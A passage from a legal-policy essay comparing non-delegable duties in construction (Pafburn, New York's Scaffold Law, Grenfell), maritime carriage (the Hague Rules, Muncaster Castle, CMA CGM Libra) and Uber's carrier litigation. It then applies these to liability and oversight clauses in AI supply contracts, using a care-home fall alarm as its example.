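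This defence is called *proportionate liability*. At common law, each wrongdoer who causes the same loss is liable for all of it, so the claimant can collect from whichever of them has money. New South Wales changed this rule for financial loss and property damage, but not personal injury, in its Civil Liability Act 2002. A court now decides how much responsibility each wrongdoer bears, and each pays only that share. If one wrongdoer is insolvent, the claimant goes without that share.

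The owners were suing under a newer statute, the Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020. Parliament passed it after structural damage forced residents out of two Sydney towers, Opal Tower in 2018 and Mascot Towers in 2019. The High Court had also held in 2014 that the builder of a block of serviced apartments owed later owners no duty of care over hidden defects. Section 37 requires anyone who carries out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid financial loss from defects, and they owe that duty to every later owner. Construction work includes design, the supply of building products, and supervising or otherwise controlling the work. A person with this duty "is not entitled to delegate" it (section 39), and no contract can exclude it.

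Chief Justice Gageler and three other judges rejected the companies' defence. They held that section 39 creates a non-delegable duty in the common-law sense, which covers subcontractors' carelessness. The Civil Liability Act treats anyone who owes such a duty as if they were vicariously liable for the person who did the work. Someone who is vicariously liable answers for all of the other person's fault, so a court cannot divide liability between them.

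How much a company answers for depends on the job it took on, so a company that builds a whole block answers for all of it, while a plumber answers for the plumbing. The certifier and the council are harder to fit under this rule, because a builder does not employ the council in any ordinary sense. The majority accepted that their position might seem anomalous, but held the two companies to their own argument, which alleged that the certifier and the council had carried out construction work and so implied that the companies had entrusted part of the job to them.

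The ruling settled only which defences the companies could raise. Nobody had yet proved a defect or any negligence, and Madarina denied that it had supervised the work. Both companies could still bring their own claims against the people they blamed.

### A leak that costs A$10 million

Suppose bad waterproofing, poor cladding and a design error cause A$10 million of damage. A court assigns 30% of the responsibility to the builder, 40% to the waterproofer, 20% to the cladding supplier and 10% to the architect. The waterproofer is insolvent and uninsured.

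| | Split liability | Unsplit liability |
|---|---|---|
| Owners recover | A$6 million | A$10 million |
| Owners lose | A$4 million | Nothing |
| Builder finally pays | A$3 million | A$7 million |
| Cladding supplier finally pays | A$2 million | A$2 million |
| Architect finally pays | A$1 million | A$1 million |
| Waterproofer finally pays | Nothing | Nothing |

The last column assumes that the builder pays the owners in full, recovers A$3 million from the supplier and the architect, and absorbs the waterproofer's share. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on who should bear that remaining A$4 million. The builder chose the waterproofer and could have checked its accounts, insisted on insurance or held back part of the price until the roof had survived a winter, while someone who bought a flat five years later could do none of these things.

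The law firm Ashurst's *A "dramatic expansion" of liability* (2025) advises builders and developers to respond to Pafburn by checking subcontractors' finances, asking them for more security and supervising them more closely. If companies follow that advice, the rule will have improved monitoring as well as compensation. The rule also saves the owners from identifying and suing every company that contributed to the leak.

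Holding a builder liable for the whole loss does little for owners if the builder has no money. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may have few assets once it has sold the flats. The Pafburn owners sued two defendants, and if both had breached duties covering the whole building, the owners needed only one to be solvent.

### The dissent

Justices Gordon, Edelman and Steward read section 39 much more narrowly. In their view, a builder cannot escape its own duty by giving part of its work to someone else, but it does not answer for work that was never its own. For example, a builder who supervises an electrician must supervise carefully. If the electrician still makes a careless mistake, the fault is the electrician's, and a court can divide the loss.

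The three dissenting judges relied mainly on the words "carries out", which do not naturally mean "agrees to have carried out". Another part of the Act prohibits people without the right registration from carrying out specialist work. A builder could not lawfully do that work itself, so the judges found it odd to treat the builder as having done it. They also expected the majority's reading to raise costs and insurance premiums, and thought Parliament would have announced such a large change.

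The dissenters read "carries out" more naturally than the majority did, but their reading leaves section 39 with little effect. A builder who supervises badly is already liable for its own negligence, so the section would matter mainly when a builder hands over the supervision itself. Their point about specialists is also too broad, since a hospital answers for its surgeons even though the members of its board cannot lawfully operate on anyone.

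### Singapore leaves it to the contract

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, had refused to put a similar duty on builders eight years earlier. *Management Corporation Strata Title Plan No 3322 v Tiong Aik Construction* (2016) concerned the Seaview, a development of 546 flats in six 22-storey blocks. The complaints from the owners' management corporation included incomplete fibre-optic cabling, foul smells in kitchens and bathrooms, and trees that dropped leaves into the swimming pool. The builder had used 21 subcontractors. The trial judge found that the builder and the architect had both chosen their subcontractors with proper care, so they could be liable for the subcontractors' negligence only if they owed a non-delegable duty.

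The judges applied the five features from Woodland and found the most important one missing, because the builder never had the management corporation in its care the way a school has its pupils. The corporation did not exist until the builder had finished. It was also not especially vulnerable, since it had a contract claim against the developer and warranties from the builder. The developer could have bargained for a clause making the builder answer for its subcontractors, presumably at a higher price. The judges added that builders have to subcontract because the industry is so specialised, and thought it too onerous to make them answer for work they might not be qualified even to supervise.

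The corporation's lawyers made Lady Hale's argument that large organisations now outsource to poorer contractors with too little insurance. The judges replied that suing someone who cannot pay is an ordinary risk of litigation and of any investment, including buying a home. Under this approach, the owners in the example above would lose the A$4 million.

The contract remedies were weaker in practice than on paper. The corporation could not have recovered substantial damages from the developer because it had failed to add all the consenting flat owners to the lawsuit in time. The judges treated this as the owners' own mistake, which is fair up to a point, but it shows how easily several hundred buyers can lose a contractual right.

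Singapore treats structural safety differently from poor workmanship. The trial judge found that the builder and architect had non-delegable duties under the Building Control Act covering safety, approved plans and building regulations, and nobody challenged that finding on appeal. Buyers have to protect themselves against poor workmanship, such as bad tiling. AI contracts could draw a similar distinction, since a company that buys invoice-sorting software can negotiate its own protection but a care-home resident with a fall alarm in her bedroom can't.

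### New York's scaffold law

New York has had a special rule for construction workers since 1885. According to *The Costs of Labor Law 240 on New York's Economy* (Hattery, Geddes and Kay, 2013), the original law applied to a person "employing or directing another", and in 1969 the legislature moved the duty to contractors, owners and their agents. State law generally prevents injured workers from suing their own employer, who must instead provide workers' compensation, a form of no-fault insurance. The 1969 change let them sue an owner or contractor further up the chain.

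Section 240(1) of the Labor Law, known as the Scaffold Law, requires owners and contractors to make sure that people working at height have scaffolds, ladders and other equipment that properly protect them. An owner that breaches this duty is liable even if it never visited the site, and the worker's own carelessness does not reduce the damages. The law exempts owners of one- and two-family houses who do not direct the work.

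Section 241(6) covers the whole site and resembles an ordinary non-delegable duty. The worker must show that someone broke a specific rule in the state's safety code and that someone in the chain of companies was negligent. The owner or main contractor is then liable for that negligence, but a court can reduce the damages if the worker was careless too.

New York's courts do not hold owners and contractors liable for every fall on a construction site, although *Supporters, opponents of New York's Scaffold Law gear up for battle* (Brodsky, 2026) describes them as responsible for all falls. In Blake v Neighborhood Housing Services (2003), a man fell when his extension ladder slid shut. He admitted that nothing was wrong with the ladder and could not say whether he had locked it. New York's highest court upheld a verdict against him because the law had not been breached and his own conduct was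 the only cause of the fall.

### What a ban on indemnities adds

A New York contractor who has to pay an injured worker usually tries to recover the money from the subcontractor who employed the worker. Section 5-322.1 of the state's General Obligations Law limits this. It voids promises in construction contracts to indemnify someone for the results of their own negligence, even if they were only partly to blame.

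Suppose a worker falls because the subcontractor failed to provide a harness, and wins $2 million from the main contractor, which did nothing wrong. The ban does not apply, because New York's highest court held in Brown v Two Exchange Plaza Partners (1990) that a contractor liable under the Scaffold Law without being negligent can enforce an indemnity. The subcontractor pays the full $2 million, if it can.

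Suppose the main contractor's site manager had ordered a guardrail removed, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on the main contractor and 60% on the subcontractor. The main contractor can recover at most $1.2 million and must bear the other $800,000. If its contract required a full indemnity regardless of fault, the courts may strike out the whole clause. The main contractor could then have to bear all $2 million, because without a valid clause New York law protects the subcontractor, as the worker's employer, from such claims unless the injury is among the gravest.

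Without the ban, the main contractor could pass the entire bill to the subcontractor, including the part caused by its own site manager. The ban leaves the contractor to pay for its own negligence, which moves that part of the cost from the second strength of rule to the third. The subcontractor still pays for its own negligence, which it would not do under a ban on all recovery, so both have a reason to be careful.

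The ban does not apply to insurance, which leaves a large gap. A main contractor can require the subcontractor to buy a policy that covers them both, and the insurer may pay a claim over the missing guardrail. The contractor bears the cost only if insurers later raise their prices or refuse to insure it.

In practice, costs move down the chain. Hattery and colleagues report that an insurer serving many of New York's school districts handled 270 Scaffold Law cases between 1989 and 2010. Most closed without any payment by the insurer or the school district, and in many of them the risk had passed to contractors and their insurers.

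### Does the law prevent injuries?

New York's politicians are again arguing over the Scaffold Law. Governor Kathy Hochul has been considering it as part of a push for more housing (Clark, 2026, *Hochul eyes 141-year-old Scaffold Law in housing push*). *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), a bill, would repeal both sections. *‘I Would Have Never Opened the Door’* (Khafagy, 2026) describes how industry groups are using racketeering lawsuits and lobbying to weaken one of the last protections that let injured workers recover lost wages.

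Supporters say owners who must pay for falls will insist on safer sites. Hattery and colleagues concluded that the law instead causes about 677 extra injuries a year. They wrote their study at the State University of New York's Rockefeller Institute of Government for the New York Civil Justice Institute. The Center for Popular Democracy's *Fatally Flawed* (2014) reports that the Civil Justice Institute paid $82,800 for the study and shared an address and phone number with the Lawsuit Reform Alliance, which campaigns against the law. The Center is not neutral either, since labour groups back the organisation.

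The study compared injury rates in four branches of construction with rates in five other industries, such as manufacturing and retail, from 2000 to 2010. The researchers then compared the gap in injury rates in New York with the gap in other states and attributed the difference to the Scaffold Law. They estimated 5.5 extra injuries per 1,000 full-time workers, or 677 among the 123,000 workers they considered most affected.

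Non-residential builders in New York had 4.12 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 6.12 in the average state. Wholesale businesses in New York had 2.75, compared with 4.93. By these figures, New York was safer in both industries, but its advantage was slightly larger in wholesale, and the method counts that kind of difference as harm done by the Scaffold Law.

The main weakness, as Richard Hurd, a labour specialist at Cornell University, pointed out in *Study Suggesting N.Y. Scaffold Law Causes Injuries Misuses Statistical Techniques* (2014), is that the law did not change during those years, so the researchers could not compare results before and after a change. Other differences between construction in New York and elsewhere could explain the result. The state has more tall buildings and more union members, who are more likely to report their injuries. The Center for Popular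 Democracy cites Texas as an example of the effect of under-reporting, because the state has one of the country's lowest rates of reported construction injuries and one of its highest rates of construction deaths.

The result's statistical significance also depends on how the standard errors are calculated. In the full model, the estimated effect was only 1.3 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The ratio rose to 3.6 only after the researchers adjusted the standard errors for similarities within each state. That adjustment is unreliable when only one state has the law, because it can make an uncertain estimate look precise.

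Illinois is a better test because it repealed a similar law in 1995. Its rate of fatal falls dropped from 8.92 per 100,000 construction workers in 1992–95 to 5.51 in 1996–2011, while New York's rose slightly, from 7.25 to 7.41. This should trouble the law's supporters, but the comparison covers only two states, and the earlier Illinois rate is based on just four years, with perhaps twenty deaths in each.

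The study's other Illinois comparison is wrong. The researchers say that Illinois had 2.7 more non-fatal injuries per 100 workers than New York before the repeal, and 0.7 fewer afterwards. But the "before" figures are averages for 1998 to 2006, a period that began three years after the repeal.

The Rockefeller Institute later backed away from the chapter on injuries, according to *Group Seeks All Drafts of Scaffold Law Report* (Seiler, 2014). The university also released emails between the researchers and the Lawsuit Reform Alliance, though the study's contract had required that contact.

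The study therefore does not show that the Scaffold Law causes injuries. The study's critics have not shown that the law prevents them either, and rely mostly on the reasonable assumption that people take more care when they have to pay for accidents. The evidence on cost is stronger. Hattery and colleagues found that insurers' expected losses in three construction trades were more than twice as high in New York as in any other large state they examined. On one $2.65 million project, a worker's claim against New York City's school-building authority settled for $1.1 million.

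### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in panels with a highly flammable plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) explains how so many companies let this happen.

The local council owned the tower, and a separate body, the Tenant Management Organisation, managed it and commissioned the work. Studio E was the architect. Rydon was the main contractor and subcontracted the cladding to Harley Facades. Exova, a fire engineering firm, prepared a fire safety strategy, and the council's building control department had to check that the design met the regulations.

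The inquiry found that Studio E, Rydon and Harley each assumed someone else was responsible for the fire safety of the outer wall. Harley thought the others, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. Exova wrote in a draft that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside, and promised to confirm this with a later analysis. It never produced that analysis, but building control still approved the work.

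Liability did not prevent these failures. Under its design-and-build contract, Rydon was responsible to the Tenant Management Organisation for the whole design, including its subcontractors' work, but it did not check the cladding properly. A company that believes someone else has checked the work sees little risk of having to pay damages, so the threat of them does not make it check again.

The care home's fall alarm could fail in the same way. Each developer may have tested its own product, the home may rely on the developers, and the monitoring centre may rely on the home, even though nobody has checked whether the alarm works in the home's bedrooms.

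Parliament responded to the fire with the Building Safety Act 2022, which gives each occupied high-rise residential building in England at least one *accountable person*. The rules cover buildings with at least two homes that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The accountable person is usually the company or public body that owns the common parts or has to repair them. If there are several, one is the principal accountable person. Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must also give the regulator a report that makes the case that the building is safe. Serious breaches are crimes punishable by up to two years in prison.

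An accountable person can hire a managing agent or a fire engineer but keeps the legal duty. The government planned to make owners appoint a building safety manager as well, but dropped this before the Act passed. Owners can therefore decide who does the work, but they must be able to show the regulator that it has been done.

Unlike the duty in Pafburn, this one requires an accountable person to take all reasonable steps, so one that hired a good fire engineer and checked the results may have complied even if the engineer made a careless mistake. The duty also begins only when people live in the building, whereas the worst mistakes at Grenfell were made during the design of the refurbishment. Separate rules now give the designers and contractors on such projects their own legal duties, and the regulator must approve the design before major work starts.

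## Carriage: seaworthy ships and safe passengers

A shipping company's main safety duty, unlike an accountable person's, applies while the company prepares the ship and largely ends when the ship leaves port. Companies that carry passengers in the United States have a stricter duty that lasts for the whole journey, and thousands of people are now trying to hold Uber to it.

### The bargain in the Hague Rules

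At common law, a company carrying goods by sea guaranteed that its ship was fit for the voyage. If the ship was unfit, the carrier was liable however careful it had been. In the nineteenth century, shipping lines used their bargaining power to exclude this liability in their contracts. Cargo owners pressed for international rules, which led to the Hague Rules, a 1924 convention. More than 95 states have ratified it or an amended version, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021).

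Under the Rules, a carrier must exercise due diligence, which means reasonable care, to make the ship seaworthy "before and at the beginning of the voyage". Seaworthiness covers the hull, the crew's competence, the charts and the state of the holds. Courts usually ask whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have fixed it before sending the ship to sea. Once a cargo owner shows that such a defect caused the loss, the carrier must prove that it took reasonable care. The Rules also void any clause in the contract of carriage that removes the duty.

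In return, carriers are not liable to cargo owners for the crew's negligence in navigating or managing the ship. If a captain carelessly hits a rock halfway through the voyage, the cargo owners bear their own losses. Sir Norman Hill, who represented British shipowners at the negotiations, said cargo owners had accepted this because they could insure against bad navigation more cheaply themselves.

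### Loose nuts on the Muncaster Castle

In May 1953, cases of ox tongues left Sydney for London on the *Muncaster Castle*. Earlier that year, the ship's owner had hired a reputable repair yard to open some valves for a routine survey. A fitter from the yard did not tighten the nuts properly when he put the valve covers back. The covers worked loose in rough weather, and seawater spoiled the cargo.

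According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgment summaries, only the fitter had been careless. The owner had a superintendent overseeing the yard, and prudent practice did not require anyone to watch a skilled fitter tighten nuts. Looking at the covers afterwards, or tapping them with a spanner, would not have revealed the fault.

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal found for the shipowner. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the owner had performed its duty by hiring a good yard and a good superintendent, and had not delegated it to the yard. According to the CML CMI Database, the judges warned that any other rule would lead to absurd results, because a carrier would have to answer for everyone who had ever built the ship, repaired it or supplied a part.

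The House of Lords reversed the lower courts just before Christmas 1960, in a case reported the following year as The Muncaster Castle. The judgment was for only £974 plus interest and costs, according to Gard's *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009).

The Lords relied partly on the history of the words "due diligence". The drafters of the Hague Rules had taken them from earlier statutes, including an American act of 1893, and courts had already read them as requiring care in the work itself, whoever did it. The Lords also saw no sense in making the owner liable if its own engineers botched a repair but not if a contractor did. Lord Radcliffe wrote that "[i]t is the work itself that delimits the area of the obligation", and the Lords could not find a workable way to separate the jobs an owner could safely leave to experts from the jobs it could not.

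The cargo owner's position mattered too. Lord Keith pointed out that shippers had already lost the old guarantee of a seaworthy ship, and would need a remedy from somewhere if the carrier were not liable either. The owner of the ox tongues had a contract with the carrier but not with the yard, and it could hardly know who had last touched a valve cover in a ship it had not chosen. The shipowner knew which yard had done the work and could claim against it, and had itself agreed to any terms that limited that claim.

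The Lords addressed the Court of Appeal's worry about absurd results by limiting when the duty begins. A carrier is not liable for a shipbuilder's hidden mistakes, because the ship had not yet come into the carrier's "orbit" when the builder made them. When the carrier takes over the ship, it must inspect it with care and skill and fix the defects it can find. Lord Keith added that an owner who had helped to design the ship or supervised its building could be liable for faults that it caused or should have noticed. The same limit explains why the employer in Davie v New Merton Board Mills was not liable for the toolmaker's mistake, since the toolmaker made it before the employer had the tool.

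Making the shipowner pay did not give it a better way to find the loose nuts. It could only have chosen another yard or had someone supervise the fitter. The Court of Appeal suggested that, after this case, leaving a fitter unsupervised might no longer count as good practice. The stronger argument for the rule is that it gives the cargo owner one identifiable company to claim from.

### A missing warning on a chart

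On 18 May 2011, the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving Xiamen, in China. The crew had a notice on board warning that many places in and around the port were shallower than the chart showed. The marked channel was deep enough, so in practice the notice meant that the ship should stay inside it. The master and second officer did not mark the warning on the chart or include it in their passage plan, the written plan for the voyage. The master left the channel to pass west of a buoy and hit a shoal.

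Salvage cost about US$9.5 million. Under the maritime principle of *general average*, everyone with property on board shares the cost of saving it, unless the shipowner's own breach caused the danger. About 8% of the cargo owners refused to pay, and the shipowner claimed roughly US$800,000 from them.

The shipowner argued that it had done its part by providing a competent crew, the right charts and notices, and a sound system of instructions and audits. It said that planning a route was navigation, which was the master's job, and that staff on shore could not second-guess the master before every departure.

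All five justices of the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Hamblen accepted that planning a route is a matter of navigation, but held that the navigation exception cannot excuse a failure to make the ship seaworthy before it sails. The master's expertise made no difference either. Much of a ship's preparation requires specialists, such as engineers and repair yards, and the carrier is responsible for all of their work. The carrier must provide good systems and a competent crew, but it still breaches its duty if the crew prepare the ship carelessly.

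The result therefore depends on when the crew make the mistake. The carrier is liable for the resulting damage if they carelessly leave a danger out of the plan before departure, but can normally rely on the exception if they make a good plan and carelessly fail to follow it at sea. Both kinds of mistake occurred on the *Libra*. The master was negligent in leaving the channel, but the trial judge found that he would probably have stayed in it if the warning had been on the chart.

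### Software does not leave port once

A duty that ends at departure suits a ship better than it suits software. Hill explained in 1921 that the duty had to stop there because a ship holed on a rock by a careless pilot is no longer seaworthy, so a duty to keep her seaworthy throughout the voyage would make the exception for navigation worthless. His argument protects a commercial bargain and is no reason to think that care matters less at sea. An owner in 1921 could also do little for a ship in mid-ocean, but the developer of the care home's fall alarm can change it in every customer's building overnight. The Rotterdam Rules, a 2008 United Nations convention meant to replace the Hague Rules, would extend the duty to the whole voyage and drop the navigation exception, but few countries have ratified them.

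One adaptation would be to treat every update as a new departure. The developer would have to take care that each version was fit for use before releasing it. As with ships, courts could judge that care by the standards of the day, which rise as equipment and practice improve. This would cover deliberate changes but miss drift, because nobody releases a new version when the home changes its night lights and the alarm starts to miss falls.

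A duty that ended at release would also leave out most monitoring, human oversight and incident response, which people do while the system is running. The *Libra* judgment partly fills the gap. Lord Hamblen said that a carrier without proper systems for carrying out and monitoring the passage plan has failed to make the ship seaworthy. By analogy, before the first night the care home would need a way to notice missed falls and a person who could switch the alarm off. But if its staff carelessly ignored those arrangements, a rule copied from the Hague Rules would excuse the home. Cargo owners can accept that because they buy insurance, but a resident has probably not insured herself against a missed alarm.

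Developers can reasonably argue that a fault matters less in a product they can patch, but only if somebody is likely to notice the fault before it does harm. Judges have considered a similar argument about portholes. An open porthole does not make a ship unseaworthy if the crew can easily reach it and would be expected to shut it before water comes in. In an 1895 case, however, cargo blocked the way to a badly closed porthole, and the carrier was liable. An alarm that gives no sign when it misses a fall is more like the blocked porthole.

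### Hidden faults in a model

The other lesson of The Muncaster Castle, that a carrier is liable for faults it could not have found, fits some AI work well. Suppose the care home hires a firm to adjust the alarm to its bedrooms, and an engineer carelessly enters a wrong setting that the home could not have found by checking. The home has put the engineer to work on a system it is already responsible for, as the shipowner did with the fitter. On the Lords' reasoning, the home should be liable to the resident and then claim against the firm.

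The original training of the model is closer to shipbuilding. If courts followed the shipping cases, the home would have to inspect what it was buying but would not be liable for hidden defects caused by the developer's carelessness. A skilled surveyor can find much of what is wrong with a ship, but an AI model gives a buyer far less to inspect, and even the company that trained it may be unable to explain why it fails on a certain kind of image. The shipbuilder exception would therefore excuse much more carelessness in AI than in shipping.

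Updates make it harder to tell a builder from a repairer. A model developer that replaces its model after the alarm is in use resembles a repairer, although the home did not ask for the work and may not know about it. Lord Radcliffe's test covers anyone whom the carrier has "implicated" in keeping the ship seaworthy. An application developer that sells the alarm with maintenance included probably meets that description, but a model developer that updates a general-purpose model for millions of customers, without knowing that one of them uses it to detect falls, probably does not. The application developer can often protect the home by staying on the old model until it has tested the new one.

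The Hague Rules' approach to proof may transfer better than either lesson. A resident would have to show only that the alarm was unfit and that this caused her injury. She would not need to work out which of four companies had been careless. The companies, which hold the logs and test results, would have to show that everyone had taken care.

### Common carriers and Uber

A *common carrier* is a business that offers to carry anyone who pays, such as a railway or a bus company. American law has traditionally required more than ordinary care of these businesses. California's Civil Code requires "utmost care and diligence" for passengers' safety, and the state's Supreme Court held in 1952 that carriers' duties are non-delegable, according to Advocate magazine (2025).

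Uber's drivers are independent contractors, and the company has long argued that it is merely a technology platform connecting them with passengers. If that is right, the ordinary contractor rule protects it when a driver assaults someone. In October 2023 a judicial panel brought 22 federal lawsuits over such assaults together before Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco. The number pending has since grown to nearly 4,000, according to Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL*.

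State law governs these claims, so the answer can differ from one journey to the next. The passengers relied on a carrier's non-delegable duty only in certain states, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025) lists test cases under the laws of thirteen states. Judges have also disagreed about California law. In 2024 Breyer held that the California carrier claims could make Uber liable for its drivers' wrongs. Advocate magazine describes this as a tacit rejection of the analysis of Judge Ethan Schulman, who was handling the parallel cases in state court. Schulman himself ruled in July 2025 that Uber was a common carrier, like a passenger train or a taxi service, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber Will Face Trial in California Rider Sexual Assault Cases* (2025) reports.

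The first federal test trial ended in February 2026, when an Arizona jury found Uber liable and awarded $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her. Uber's lawyers had stressed that the driver passed several background checks, according to the ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*.

The next case, in North Carolina, was decided on the carrier's duty itself. On 10 April 2026 Breyer ruled that Uber "clearly qualifies as a common carrier" and owed the passenger a non-delegable duty. He pointed to Uber's advertising and its control over fares, ride matching, payments and safety measures (Top Class Actions, 2026). The jury therefore had much less to decide. On 20 April it found that the driver had committed battery by grabbing the passenger's leg during a ride in 2019, and awarded her $5,000 (Law360, 2026). *Uber Signals Appeal Of NC Bellwether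 Loss In Assault MDL* (Fowler, 2026) reports that Uber gave notice in May that it would appeal.

Breyer used the advertising even though in 2025 he had dismissed fraud claims based on slogans such as "Stay safe tonight. Use Uber." He thought them too vague to mislead a reasonable customer about the risk of assault. A company can therefore take on a carrier's duty by presenting itself as the provider of the ride, even if it makes no specific promise about safety. Woodland drew a similar line between providing a service and arranging it.

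Uber settled the third federal test case, brought by a Texas woman, just before opening statements in early October 2026, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*. The appeal in the North Carolina case could still undo the ruling that supports the verdict there.

A California arbitrator has held Uber liable without relying on a non-delegable duty. In August 2023 a driver stopped beside an Orange County freeway because a passenger was vomiting. Her friend, 23-year-old Emily Normandin-Parker, wandered into traffic and died. Uber argued that it was protected by Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that confirmed drivers' status as contractors. The arbitrator, a retired judge, found that the main voter materials did not mention the companies' liability. He held Uber vicariously liable and awarded Normandin-Parker's parents $40 million (Sumagaysay, 2026,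 *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*). Uber disagrees with the decision, which does not bind any court.

People outside the car have a weaker claim than passengers. In 2023 a federal court in North Carolina, where Uber later lost, rejected a non-delegable duty claim against DoorDash after one of its delivery drivers hit and killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's parents could not argue that DoorDash had accepted their child as a passenger. According to JD Supra's *DeRose for Estate of DeRose v. DoorDash, Inc*, they argued instead that delivering food ordered through an app was inherently dangerous work.

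The passengers' complaint against Uber also alleges that the company knew cameras in cars would deter assaults but did not require them, partly because doing so would weaken its argument that drivers were independent contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 17* (2024) sets this out as an allegation, not a finding. An incentive to avoid monitoring is plausible, because a company that supervises its contractors closely starts to look like their employer. A carrier's non-delegable duty reduces that incentive, since the company is liable for the driver's wrong whether or not it installed a camera. Some of the incentive remains because Breyer relied on Uber's control over rides when considering whether it was a carrier. If courts decided who counts as a carrier only by what the company offers the public, a company could watch its contractors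 as closely as it liked without adding to its liability for them.

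## AI supply contracts: what indemnities and liability caps do to care

A shipowner that has paid for spoiled cargo can claim against the repair yard whose fitter left the nuts loose. Similarly, a care home that has paid an injured resident would claim against the company that sold it the fall alarm, and that company would claim against the model developer. How much each recovers depends on its contracts. The contracts also affect how careful each company is, because a company that expects someone else to pay for an accident has less reason to spend money preventing it.

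### Cover for copyright, but not for injuries

The large model developers promise to pay some of their customers' legal bills. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in effect since 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its model or the model's output infringes intellectual property, and pays any judgment. It makes no such promise about other kinds of harm. Anthropic would normally pay if a novelist sued the maker of the fall alarm because Anthropic trained the model on her books, but not if a resident sued because the alarm missed her fall.

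OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make a similar promise to business customers whose output infringes someone's rights. The promise does not cover beta products. It also does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.

Google promised in 2023 to cover claims about both its training data and its models' output, and Google Cloud gave copyright infringement as the example. In ConductAtlas's summary of the Google Cloud terms dated 12 October 2026, the indemnity still covers only intellectual property. Microsoft also indemnifies output, provided customers comply with its safety filters, according to State of AI, an industry guide. Many smaller companies offer less. State of AI cites a March 2025 analysis by the contract-data company TermScout, in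 which only 33% of AI vendors offered any intellectual-property indemnity.

### Twelve months' fees

For everything else, a customer can recover little. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI set the same limit in its May 2025 services agreement, and ConductAtlas reports that the version in force since 1 January 2026 keeps it. Google's limit is also twelve months' fees, or $5,000 for free services, according to SaaSGuard's May 2026 review of its terms.

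If the maker of the fall alarm paid $60,000 for its model last year, it could recover at most $60,000 towards a $10 million loss. It might recover nothing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude indirect and consequential losses, and either could argue that this covers compensation paid to somebody else's resident. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifted the limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although their limit applies only as far as the law allows.

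AI companies limit their liability slightly more often than other software companies do. TermScout found that 88% of AI contracts capped the vendor's liability, compared with 81% of contracts for online software generally. Only 38% of the AI contracts capped the customer's liability, compared with 44% of the online software contracts.

Customers give wider indemnities than they receive. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that builds a product on its models must indemnify OpenAI against any claim related to that product, and the twelve-month limit does not apply to this indemnity. So if a resident sued OpenAI over the alarm, the alarm's maker would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. Google requires a similar indemnity for customers' applications. Anthropic's version covers breaches of its usage rules and claims related to the customer's inputs. Bedroom footage is an input,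 so Anthropic could argue that a claim about a missed fall is covered, at least if Anthropic had not itself broken the law or the contract.

These contract terms do not bind the resident, who never agreed to them. She could sue the model developer for her whole loss if it owed her a duty of care, though the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that the developer of a general-purpose model usually would. English law also stops a business from using a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But in Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) (1987), a case about a fatal accident with a hired excavator, the Court of Appeal held that this rule protects the victim and does not prevent two companies from agreeing which of them will finally pay. A contract can also limit or exclude a hospital's right to contribution from its supplier.

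### Oversight without the means

Model developers also leave human oversight to the customer. Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding where a person should review the output, and requires them to warn their own users to check facts independently. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make customers responsible for what its AI agents do, and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Hospitals that use OpenAI's healthcare product must not rely primarily or solely on the output to make decisions about patients.

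Google has gone further by forbidding some uses, and in October 2026 it extended its ban on high-risk activities to cover AI agents explicitly. In an older version of its office-software terms, reproduced in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, Google warned that output was "not designed for or intended to meet Customer's regulatory, legal, or other obligations". This gave a care home with a non-delegable duty clear warning that buying the software would not discharge that duty.

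This arrangement is reasonable because a model developer with millions of customers doesn't know that one of them points a camera at a bed, or how many carers are on duty. But it makes the application developer responsible, and that company can write the same clause into its own contract with the care home. The care home, which knows the residents best, then has to oversee a model it knows less about than either developer does.

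The contracts give the home little help with that job. OpenAI's 2025 agreement entitled customers to one security audit report a year, which would not show that the model had become worse at recognising people in the dark. OpenAI also had to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and they then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that kept every feature but caused the service to miss more falls might not have triggered that notice.

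Both companies can also suspend a customer's access. Anthropic may do so if someone attacks its services, for example, and accepts no liability for the consequences. A home that uses such an alarm therefore needs a plan for nights when the model is unavailable, such as going back to hourly rounds.

Under Anthropic's terms, neither side may delegate its obligations without the other's consent, except that Anthropic may transfer them to an affiliate or a buyer of its business. The transferring party remains bound even when the transfer is permitted. This resembles the rule in Dalton v Angus, but it covers only the obligations written into the contract, which do not include accuracy.

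### What the home saves by monitoring

Suppose a serious failure of the fall alarm would injure several residents and cost $10 million. Without regular monitoring, the chance of such a failure is 2% a year. Monitoring costs the home $40,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected loss from $200,000 a year to $100,000. The home would therefore be spending $40,000 a year to save $100,000.

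Assume that the home always has to compensate the residents in full, because of its non-delegable duty, and can then claim on an indemnity from the company that sold it the alarm. What it saves by monitoring is the reduction in risk multiplied by the part of the loss that it cannot recover:

saving = 0.01 × ($10 million − amount recovered)

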